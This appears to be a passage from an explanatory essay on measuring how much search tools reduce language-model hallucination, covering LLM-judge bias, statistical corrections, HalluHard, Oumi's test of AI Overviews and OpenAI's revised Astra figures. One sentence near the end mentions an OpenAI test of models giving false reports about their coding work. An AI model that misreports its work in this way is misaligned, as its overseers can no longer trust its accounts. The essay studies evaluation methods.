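Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 in both runs. In the baseline run, it flags 95% of the 42.5% of answers that are hallucinations and 10% of the 57.5% that are not, so the measured rate is 40.4% + 5.75%, or 46.1%. The same calculation gives 33.4% for the run with search.

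| Classifier | Without search | With search | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 42.5% | 27.5% | 15 points |
| Specificity 0.90 in both runs | 46.1% | 33.4% | 12.75 points |
| Specificity 0.90 without search, 0.75 with it | 46.1% | 44.3% | 1.9 points |

When the error rates are equal in both runs, the false positives partly cancel out and the effect shrinks in a predictable way:

measured effect = true effect × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

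The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 0.85 here. J is above zero for any judge that is better than chance, so if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the tool, they can make the tool look less useful but can't make a helpful tool look harmful.

Unequal error rates can hide or reverse the tool's effect. In the last row of the table, the judge rejects a quarter of the sound answers in the run with search because they contain extra true details. Judges given the faithfulness instruction of Valjakka and colleagues also rejected answers for this reason. The 15-point drop in specificity raises the measured rate with search by 10.9 points (15% of the 72.5% of answers that are sound), which removes almost the entire effect. If specificity in that run fell below about 0.72, search would appear to increase hallucination.

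The confidence interval does not account for the bias caused by the judge's mistakes. If the mistakes on the two answers to a question are otherwise unrelated, the paired interval for the measured 1.9-point effect runs from −4.3 to 8.0 points, which excludes the true effect of 15 points. Asking more questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Correcting the rates

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect screening tests:

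corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.461 − 0.10)/0.85, or 42.5%, for the baseline run and (0.4425 − 0.25)/0.70, or 27.5%, for the run with search. The correction therefore recovers the full 15-point effect.

It does so only because each run has its own specificity. If the researcher had measured the judge's errors on baseline answers and used them for both runs, the corrected rate with search would be 40.3% and the effect 2.2 points, hardly better than with no correction.

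*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data how badly a shared correction can go wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

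| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error larger because it divides by J, which was only 0.38 for Qwen's answers. Separate corrections removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, which means the judge barely distinguished the right ones from the wrong ones.

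A correction based on few human labels can also produce impossible results. If the measured rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to film recommendations using a specificity estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates are negative.

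### Uncertain error rates and prediction-powered inference

The correction uses estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the final interval has to include their uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for a single run. Its squared standard error is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + h² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

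where p is the measured rate, h the corrected rate, c the specificity and s the sensitivity. The sample sizes are n answers with the judge's labels, and m₀ sound answers and m₁ hallucinations with human labels as well. The last two terms in the square brackets come from the human-labelled sample, and dividing by J² magnifies everything when the judge is poor.

A bootstrap can do the same for the difference between the runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written peer reviews, provides a template. In each of 10,000 rounds, its analysis resamples whole papers, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and applies the correction. For a tool study, the researcher would resample the questions that have only the judge's labels separately from the human-labelled ones, keeping both answers to each question together.

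*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that starts with the effect calculated from the judge's labels and adds the average error in that effect, measured as human minus judge on the questions humans also labelled. The method doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the constructed example, the judge's labels give an effect of 1.9 points. If human labels give an effect 13.1 points larger than the judge's labels do on the same questions, the corrected effect is 15 points.

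When the judge is poor, this can be less precise than ignoring it and using only the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem with a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

effect = human effect on labelled questions + λ × (judge's effect on other questions − judge's effect on labelled questions)

A useless judge gets a weight of zero, which leaves the human estimate unchanged.

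To compare the methods, suppose raters label both answers to 200 further questions of the same kind, while the 400 original questions have only the judge's labels. As before, the judge has specificities of 0.90 and 0.75, and its mistakes on the two answers are unrelated. These are the intervals to expect around an effect of 15 points.

| Method | Expected 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, if the judge's error rates were known exactly | 6.9 to 23.1 |
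| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates estimated from the 200 questions | 3.0 to 27.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.9 to 24.1 |
| Human labels on the 200 questions, without the judge | 7.7 to 22.3 |
| PPI++ | 8.8 to 21.2 |

The human labels alone do better than the Rogan–Gladen correction, even though the correction uses 400 more questions. Lee and colleagues likewise found that on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. PPI++ improves only modestly on the human labels here, so a researcher with a judge like this one would gain more from extra human labels than from more questions for the judge.

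Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. However, prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under study. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the answers under study, while Rogan–Gladen stays accurate as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Rogan–Gladen therefore suits a study that reuses old labels or deliberately labels extra hallucinations. PPI++ is the better choice for a study that has labelled a random sample of questions in both runs.

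PPI++ cannot correct for a small or unrepresentative set of human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. Using a second judge gave nearly the same estimate. Both estimates relied on the same human-labelled questions, so the most likely explanation is that those questions happened to favour Gemma.

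None of these methods can correct a mistake that the human raters share.

### Recomputing the effect under other choices

Competent researchers might choose different hedge rules, classifiers or framings. Recomputing the effect for every reasonable combination shows how much the result depends on these choices. Researchers can apply a new hedge rule or classifier to the stored answers, but each new framing needs its own runs with and without the tool.

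The constructed example has known totals for two framings, the neutral one and the one that invites abstention. Suppose that when the prompt invites abstention, 20 of the 120 wrong answers without search are hedged, as are 50 of the 100 wrong answers with search. Only the content rule counts these hedged wrong answers as hallucinations. Judge A has a specificity of 0.90 in both runs, while Judge B's specificity falls to 0.75 with search. Both judges have a sensitivity of 0.95, and neither judge's labels are corrected.

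| Framing and hedge rule | Human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, content rule | 15.0 | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Neutral, wording rule | 17.5 | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Abstention invited, content rule | 5.0 | 4.3 | −7.0 |
| Abstention invited, wording rule | 12.5 | 10.6 | −2.5 |

The twelve figures for the reduction in the hallucination rate range from −7.0 to 17.5 points. This range is not a confidence interval, and the average of the figures is not useful because adding another judge like B would lower it.

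The columns estimate the same quantity, so human labels can settle the differences between them. Judge B fails validation because its error rates differ so much between the runs. Its uncorrected results are therefore not a reasonable alternative to the raters' figures, and correcting them would bring them back to those figures. Without Judge B's column, the reduction ranges from 4.3 to 17.5 points, so search lowers the hallucination rate under every remaining combination.

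The rows differ because the definitions of a hallucination and the instructions to the model differ, not because of measurement error. Better labelling would not remove these differences, so a study should report them as findings.

Each figure in the grid also has sampling error. If 30% of the questions change label when the prompt invites abstention, the interval for the 5-point effect runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points. The effect has the same direction in every row, but this row by itself doesn't rule out that search has no effect.

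The data of Valjakka and colleagues include classifications by seven judges, each given two instructions. According to their human annotator, Mistral-7B's hallucination rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than Gemma-2-9B's. Across all combinations of judge and instruction, the gap ranged from −9.7 to 32.0 points. It ranged from 10.3 to 21.0 points with the instruction that matches the annotator's criterion and the four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed best with the annotator. Validation against the annotator was therefore enough to show which model hallucinated more, but the estimated gap still varied by about a factor of two.

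As with paraphrases, the researcher should fix the main combination in advance and present the others as checks on it.

A study that tests several tools or models for significance must also correct for the number of tests, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Holm's method does this by lowering the significance threshold. With 36 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction, although a rough calculation suggests that each would have passed as a single test. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only the overall scores were public. A paired test, which needs each model's answers to each question, might have confirmed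 some of those gaps.

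## What comparisons with and without tools have found

Few published studies ask the same model the same questions with and without a tool and report both hallucination rates. Several better-known comparisons also changed the model or the questions, so it's hard to know how much of the difference came from the tool.

### Comparisons that changed more than the tool

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford-led team (Magesh, Surani and colleagues) put about 200 legal questions to GPT-4 without a database and to three commercial AI legal research products that search legal databases. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17%.

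Each product combines a language model with its vendor's own instructions, database and search software, and any of these could explain the gaps of 10 to 26 points between the products and GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI also gave refusals or other incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, and over 40% of its remaining answers were hallucinations. The comparison is useful to a law firm choosing a product, but it doesn't show a developer what adding search to GPT-4 would do.

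Other comparisons use different questions with and without tools. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* presents results from Google's FACTS benchmark as evidence that search tools help. FACTS tests memory and search on separate sets of questions, so a higher search score could also be due to easier questions.

In a 2024 paper on prompting and external tools, Liam Barkley and Brink van der Merwe found that agents with tools can hallucinate significantly more than models without them on the same benchmarks. They attributed this to the added complexity of using tools. Later work has studied parts of that complexity separately. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for example, found that a small model given an empty tool could lose most of its accuracy on financial tables without receiving any misleading information.

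Much larger models have a similar problem when a search turns up nothing useful. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They used BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions normally take many searches to answer. The models first answered without tools, then with a search tool whose index no longer contained the documents that supported the answers.

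| Model | No tools | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, so a model that failed to confirm its guess and declined to answer would score lower without hallucinating. The drop may therefore consist largely of abstentions. Still, the experiment shows that a fruitless search can make a model abandon a correct answer, and every model in this test did worse than it had without a tool.

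The models also used relevant evidence less than a third of the time, and more than half of their queries came from their own reasoning rather than from earlier results. MiniMax scored 44.5% from memory, which shows why a high score with search is weak evidence about the effect of search unless the study includes a baseline without it.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports tests of its models on requests for long factual answers, with browsing on and off. The requests came from two benchmarks: LongFact, which asks about concepts and objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had reported hallucination rates of 0.7% on LongFact's concepts, 0.8% on its objects and 1.0% on FActScore. The older o3 model had rates between 4.5% and 5.7%.

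Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family can still reach a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact with browsing off. Browsing lowered the rate by a few tenths of a point. Even a perfect search tool could have removed only about one error per hundred claims, because LongFact covers well-documented topics that these models already know.

Search reduces errors far more on SimpleQA than on LongFact, mainly because SimpleQA's questions are much harder to answer from memory. GPT-5 got about 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong in tests by Kalai and colleagues. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search, which leaves at most 4.9% wrong. The reduction of roughly 39 points is about a hundred times the reduction on LongFact, though it is approximate because the two SimpleQA results may come from different reasoning settings.

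OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from later in 2025, gives SimpleQA results for two versions of GPT-5 but no matching figures with browsing. The hallucination rate was 49% for the August version and 52% for the October one, while accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. A researcher who ran the baseline in August and the search condition in October, both under the name "GPT-5", would have included this change in the estimate of the tool's effect.

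OpenAI also measured errors on real ChatGPT traffic. Browsing was on throughout, so the results compare models rather than performance with and without a tool, but they are a good example of how to handle answer length.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
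| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI reports the number of correct claims, so readers can work out the number of wrong ones, which is about 0.34 per response for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3. Answers from gpt-5-thinking contain almost as many correct claims as o3's, so it did not get its lower error rate by saying much less. This is a little less clear for gpt-5-main (GPT-5 without extended reasoning), which made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o. A comparison with and without a tool could report the same three measures.

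### HalluHard's two comparisons

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of this kind. The team tested 15 model configurations without search but only two of them with it: Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on). They left Google's Gemini out of the search tests because their judge couldn't open the links its search returned, and the open-weight models because their interfaces had no built-in search.

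The benchmark has 950 opening questions in four domains:

- **Legal cases (250).** The team took 200 from the Stanford study of legal products and had a language model write another 50 from past California bar exams.
- **Research questions (250).** A model wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.
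- **Medical guidelines (250).** These come from guidelines that were public before 2023.
- **Coding (200).** These are requests in Python, R, Scala and Elixir, such as one for five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

The research and medical sources all predate the models' training cut-offs, so search had no head start from recent events.

Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, each written by another language model that has read the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. In the first three domains, the team ran 100 of the questions and checked up to five claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims per run. In coding, they ran all 200 questions and counted hallucinated responses rather than individual claims. A coding response counts as a hallucination if it installs or imports a package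 that doesn't exist, or calls a function that doesn't exist or can't take the inputs given.

| Domain | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
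| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for both Opus and GPT-5.2-thinking with search, which is right for Opus but too low for GPT-5.2-thinking.

Search lowered the average hallucination rate by 29.8 points for Opus and 15.6 for GPT-5.2-thinking, while the upgrade from GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking had lowered it by 11. But these averages weight the four domains equally, even though the rate is a share of responses in coding and a share of claims in the other three. In research and medicine, search lowered the average rate by 55 points for Opus and 24 for GPT-5.2-thinking. In law and coding, it lowered the average by 4 points for Opus and 7 for GPT-5.2-thinking. "Web search halves hallucination" is therefore a fair description of Opus's results on this mix of questions, but it doesn't apply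 much more broadly.

Which model does better with search also depends on the domain. Opus's hallucination rate was 23 points lower than GPT-5.2-thinking's on research questions but 13 points higher in coding.

### Sources that exist and sources that support the claim

A claim fails HalluHard's test if the cited source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately.

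| Share of claims | Opus, no search | Opus, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or misdescribed | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Claim not supported | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Either failure | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |

The two failures overlap almost entirely, since a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the top row from the bottom row leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. These fell from about 45% of claims to 23% for Opus, and from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

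Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement with search came from citing real papers more often, and the share of all claims that misreported a real paper hardly changed. The result looks better when counting only claims with a real source, which search made much more common. The unsupported share of those claims fell from 66% to 49% (for Opus, from 74% to 24%). I find the share of all claims more useful for a reader checking a whole GPT-5.2-thinking answer, who will still find about as many misreported papers as before.

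Some of the failures in the top row are clerical errors. HalluHard's judge rejected one reference because it gave an article's pages as 637–644 when the publisher's record shows 637–645. A model usually gets such details right when it copies a reference from a search result, but often gets them wrong when it recalls the reference from memory. Part of the fall from 38.6% to 7.0% therefore comes from more accurate citation details, which matter more in a legal brief than in a chat.

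Claude cited many more encyclopaedia pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that it couldn't open from the links. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why GPT's citations supported its claims less often. If so, Claude's advantage came partly from citing sources that are easier to read, and a scientist might still prefer a reference to the original paper.

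A baseline rate of 84% means that 84% of the claims had a bad citation or a source that didn't support them. Many of those claims may still be true, so none of these figures is a rate of false statements. Requiring citations probably also makes search look more helpful than it would on a test of factual correctness.

### Where the pairing ends

HalluHard's runs with and without a tool share only their opening questions, because a model writes each follow-up after reading the earlier answers. The published rates average all three turns, so they compare whole conversations rather than answers to the same questions.

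It is unclear which run gets the harder follow-up questions. A detailed answer with real references might lead to a more specialised question, while an answer full of invented cases might lead to a question about one of those cases, and such a question has no good answer.

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. If so, a model that makes fewer mistakes in the first turn because of search has fewer to repeat, and the average across turns includes this indirect benefit. Someone having a long conversation does get that benefit, but it isn't part of the effect of search on a single question.

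Mistakes carried over from earlier turns seem too few to explain the large reductions. On research questions without search, Opus gave 256 incorrect references in the first turn and repeated 10 of them (4%) in later turns. GPT-5.2-thinking repeated 19 of 152 (12.5%). A model can build on a mistake without repeating the reference, so these counts are a lower limit on carry-over. In coding, hallucination rates fell in later turns, apparently because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

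### Which differences are larger than chance

The 1,500 claims from 100 conversations are not 1,500 independent observations, although Fan and colleagues describe their claim counts as large enough for a reliable estimate. A cautious calculation treats each conversation as a single observation, as if all its claims were right or wrong together, which gives 100 observations per run in the first three domains and 200 in coding. This calculation also ignores the pairing in the first turn, so the true intervals are probably narrower than the ones it produces.

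| Domain | Reduction for Opus | Cautious 95% interval | Reduction for GPT-5.2-thinking | Cautious 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 11.8 points | −2 to 25 | −2.1 points | −15 to 11 |
| Research questions | 54.4 points | 43 to 66 | 22.7 points | 10 to 36 |
| Medical guidelines | 56.4 points | 45 to 68 | 25.2 points | 12 to 38 |
| Coding | −3.3 points | −12 to 5 | 16.4 points | 8 to 25 |

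Five of the eight reductions are clearly larger than chance would explain, even under this assumption. Opus's reduction in legal cases probably is too, because claims in one conversation don't all fail together.

The hallucination rate rose with search in two comparisons. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in legal cases rose by 2.1 points, but its rate without search varied much more than that with reasoning effort. It was 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's increase in coding came mostly from Elixir, where its rate rose by 8.7 points. Its rate rose by less than 3 points in Python and Scala and did not rise in R. With 150 responses per language, the 8.7-point increase could easily be chance.

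HalluHard also reports hallucination rates for the open-weight model GLM-4.7 at three temperatures, which set the randomness of its word choice. It found no meaningful effect on the average, but the rate in legal cases ranged from 64.6% to 69.4%, and the rate in coding from 57.5% to 60.3%. The increases of two or three points with search are about the size of this variation, so HalluHard is poor evidence that search makes either model worse at anything. It is better evidence that search did little for GPT-5.2-thinking in legal cases, although the interval is also consistent with a moderate benefit.

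### Answer length and the judge

A single error is enough to fail a coding response, so longer programs alone could explain the increase in Opus's coding failure rate. If errors are independent, a model that fails on 25.7% of its responses would fail on 29.0% after writing 15% more code of the same quality. Fan and colleagues don't report how long the programs were.

In the other domains, the team argues that checking a fixed number of claims per response keeps the models comparable. This stops long answers from dominating the rate, but a model could still lower its rate by adding easy claims. Padding alone would have to be extreme to lower Opus's rate from 84.0% without search to 29.6% with it. With the same number of unsupported claims per answer, Opus would have needed to write almost three times as many claims, and every added claim would have to be supported.

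Judge error is harder to rule out as an explanation for the reductions. A human annotator reviewed the judge's decisions on 100 legal claims and agreed with 86% of its decisions about whether the source supported the claim. Agreement was 87.9% for research questions. If the judge mislabelled 14% of the claims in each run, and its only errors were marking sound claims as hallucinations in the baseline run and missing hallucinations in the search run, correcting them would shrink any reduction by 28 points. Opus's reduction on research questions would still be 26 points, but GPT-5.2-thinking's 22.7-point reduction would disappear.

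Mistakes that lopsided are unlikely, but some of the judge's tendencies do favor answers written with search. It is stricter than the human annotators about ambiguous references, such as an author and a year with no title, which a model working from memory probably writes more often. It also records no hallucination when a page won't load, so it can miss a bad citation to a live website. The published agreement rates don't separate answers written with search from those written without it, so the size of this bias is unknown.

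The human checks cover only research questions and legal cases. The medical results depend on the judge working about as well on guidelines as on papers, which is plausible because the procedure is nearly the same. The coding results depend on a different procedure, in which GPT-5-mini reads the whole response and searches the web. GPT-5.2-thinking improved on coding in all four languages, with reductions of 11 to 19 points, but a few hundred human labels from both runs would make this result much more convincing.

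## Reporting a rate and checking a published one

HalluHard does not report its judge's agreement with human annotators separately for each run. Adding those figures to a table would have taken one more line and shown readers whether the judge favours answers written with search.

### What a reader needs to recompute a rate

The most useful thing a study can publish is a file with one row per answer. For the constructed example, the file would have 800 rows, two for each question. Each row would hold the full reply, its outcome, any hedge, the tool calls and the judge's label. Whether or not a study can release such a file, its report should contain:

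1. The questions and the answer key, with an account of how the researchers chose them. Without these, nobody can tell a model's mistake from a mistake in the key. If the questions have to stay private, the report can still give their number and a sample.
2. The full prompts, including the system's standing instructions and the tool's description. In the constructed example, inviting the model to abstain cut the measured benefit of search from 15 points to 5.
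3. The tool's settings and call logs. They distinguish a model that chose not to search from one whose searches timed out.
4. The model version, reasoning effort, sampling settings and dates of both runs. OpenAI's August and October versions of GPT-5 had hallucination rates of 49% and 52% on the same test.
5. The counts of all five outcomes in both runs, plus the four paired counts. The outcome counts let a reader change the denominator or the hedge rule, and the paired counts give the confidence interval.
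6. The classifier's exact instruction and version, its error rates in each run, and the number of human labels behind them. GPT-5.4 put Mistral-7B's hallucination rate at 58.7% with one instruction and 99.0% with another.
7. The analyses that the researchers fixed in advance, with the date. The grid of alternative analyses for the constructed example ran from −7.0 to 17.5 points, so anyone who chose among them afterwards could report almost any result.
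8. A dated log of corrections. Artificial Analysis has revised the AA-Omniscience questions, and Sadi and colleagues have relabelled 247 replies. A reader who finds two different figures for one study needs to know which is current.

If there is room for only one of these, it should be the outcome counts, because a hallucination rate alone doesn't show how many questions the model answered correctly. Suppose a company announces that search cut its model's hallucination rate from 42.5% to 27.5% of 400 questions. If the model abstained on 30 questions with search, it answered 260 correctly. If it abstained on 200, it answered only 90 correctly, down from 170 without search.

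### Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above ordinary search results. The AI startup Oumi tested them for The New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Times article, syndicated in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports 4,326 searches in each round. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked websites did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

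*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a program that entered each SimpleQA question into Google and captured the AI Overview and the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with the answer key, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked whether the passages supported each claim.

An overview can pass one of these checks and fail the other. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in 1986, but the linked Wikipedia page gave both years, so the wrong answer had some support.

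The results cover far fewer than 4,326 overviews because Oumi kept only those whose links all led to specific passages it could retrieve. That left 1,609 for Gemini 3. Oumi's comparison of the two rounds on the same questions covers only 158.

| Outcome on the 158 shared questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Right and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
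| Unsupported share of right answers (calculated) | 42% | 60% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews, but the newspaper presents them as shares of the correct ones. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, calls them shares of searches. That is closer to correct, but a reader would assume it meant all 4,326 searches.

The 19-point rise in unsupported answers is too large to be chance. Treating the rounds as separate samples gives it a rough 95% interval of 8 to 30 points, and gives the 5-point gain in accuracy on the same questions an interval of −1 to 11. Pairing the answers by question might narrow both intervals, but Webb doesn't report how many overviews changed in each direction. The better-known gain from 85% to 91% is presumably based on more overviews, though apparently not on the same questions in both rounds.

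Longer overviews might explain part of the rise, because an overview fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. If claims were independent and equally reliable in both rounds, Gemini 3 would have had to make about 70% more claims per overview to produce the whole increase. Webb's counts give about three claims per overview for Gemini 3, but there is no matching figure for Gemini 2.

### Objections to the test

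Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for.

Errors in SimpleQA affect the measured accuracy much more than the change in accuracy between tests. Its designers think roughly 3% of the questions are faulty. If all of these had counted against Google, they would account for a third of the 9% error rate in February, but October's test drew on the same set, so they could have affected both results. Google prefers a version with about a quarter as many questions and fact-checked answers, though Webb points out that Gemini models' accuracy differs by only about three points between the two sets.

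Google has a stronger case when it says that the questions are unrepresentative. OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so the error rate doesn't carry over to ordinary searches. Sims nevertheless applies a 10% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year and gets more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This assumes that every search is as difficult as a SimpleQA question and that every search produces an overview. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out that some searches don't produce one.

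Google's preferred question set wouldn't solve this problem because its questions also come from SimpleQA. It also isn't obvious that real searches have a lower error rate. SimpleQA's questions are hard to answer from memory, but they have settled answers, whereas people also search for news. The Times article opens with a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He got an overview stating that there were no credible reports of the death, directly above a newspaper story about it. A random sample of real searches would show how common such errors are, and Google is in the best position to draw one.

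Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 was incorrect 28% of the time without search, while Oumi found an error rate of 9% with search. The 19-point difference may not be due to search alone, because the figures come from different testers and perhaps different questions. The model may have differed too. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google was probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3 in search at the time.

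Some readers of the newspaper's article questioned whether one AI can validly evaluate another. Webb replies that this is accepted practice, including at Google. That is true, but it doesn't show that HallOumi++ was accurate. The direct evidence of its accuracy is a human check of 25 correct overviews, which found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

A check that small can rule out only very high error rates. If the 25 overviews were typical of February's, about 11 of them were fully supported. For checker error to create the whole rise from 42% to 60%, HallOumi++ would have had to wrongly flag about 31% of the fully supported overviews in February and none in October. A checker with a 31% error rate would make no mistakes on 11 such overviews only 2% of the time. A checker with half that error rate would create half the rise and make no mistakes 16% of the time. Webb also doesn't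 specify which round the 25 came from.

The criterion for support is another source of doubt. HallOumi++ apparently checked claims against only the linked passages, so it would reject a claim supported elsewhere on the same page. Its labels include "inferred" and "common knowledge", and Webb doesn't say whether these count as unsupported. Oumi had not released the model when Webb wrote, so outsiders couldn't rerun the check with different rules.

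These objections therefore undermine the estimates of errors per hour much more than they undermine the finding about sources. Overviews probably did become harder to verify from the passages they linked to, but how much harder is uncertain.

### The Astra figure that changed and changed back

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra went through several versions on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026) compared Internet Archive copies of the post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon with the hallucination rate and four other metrics changed.

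| Version of the post | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI's Filipino version of the post still had the original figures on 10 September.

The revision narrowed the gap between the two models only slightly, from 8.0 percentage points to 7.4, but it raised the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from 2.9 to 4.7. Anyone who quoted the ratio after the revision would have reported a much bigger improvement than someone who quoted it before.

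An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Only variation between runs is noise in the usual sense. A different checkpoint or scaffold is a different system, so readers need to know which one a figure describes.

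OpenAI raised Sol's cybersecurity score from 5.5% to 11.5% and explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Forlini's article contains no comparable explanation for the hallucination rate.

Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI says late changes like these are common, and he wants companies to report what they changed in the test. OpenAI does something like this in the dated change log of Astra's system card. In an entry for 22 September, for example, the company says it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. Readers would have learned from a similar note on the launch post whether the 2% was a mistake, a different setting or a second run.

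### Questions to ask about a published rate

The questions below apply to any hallucination rate. The answers are for Astra's 4.2%.

1. **What counts as a hallucination?** The results table calls the test an "internal hallucination benchmark" without defining it. It probably measures false claims about the model's own capabilities.
2. **What is the denominator?** It is unknown. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items.
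3. **How did the testers choose the prompts?** This is also unknown. For a related test of false reports about coding work, OpenAI deliberately selected tasks likely to provoke dishonest behaviour. If it did the same here, the rate in ordinary use would be lower.
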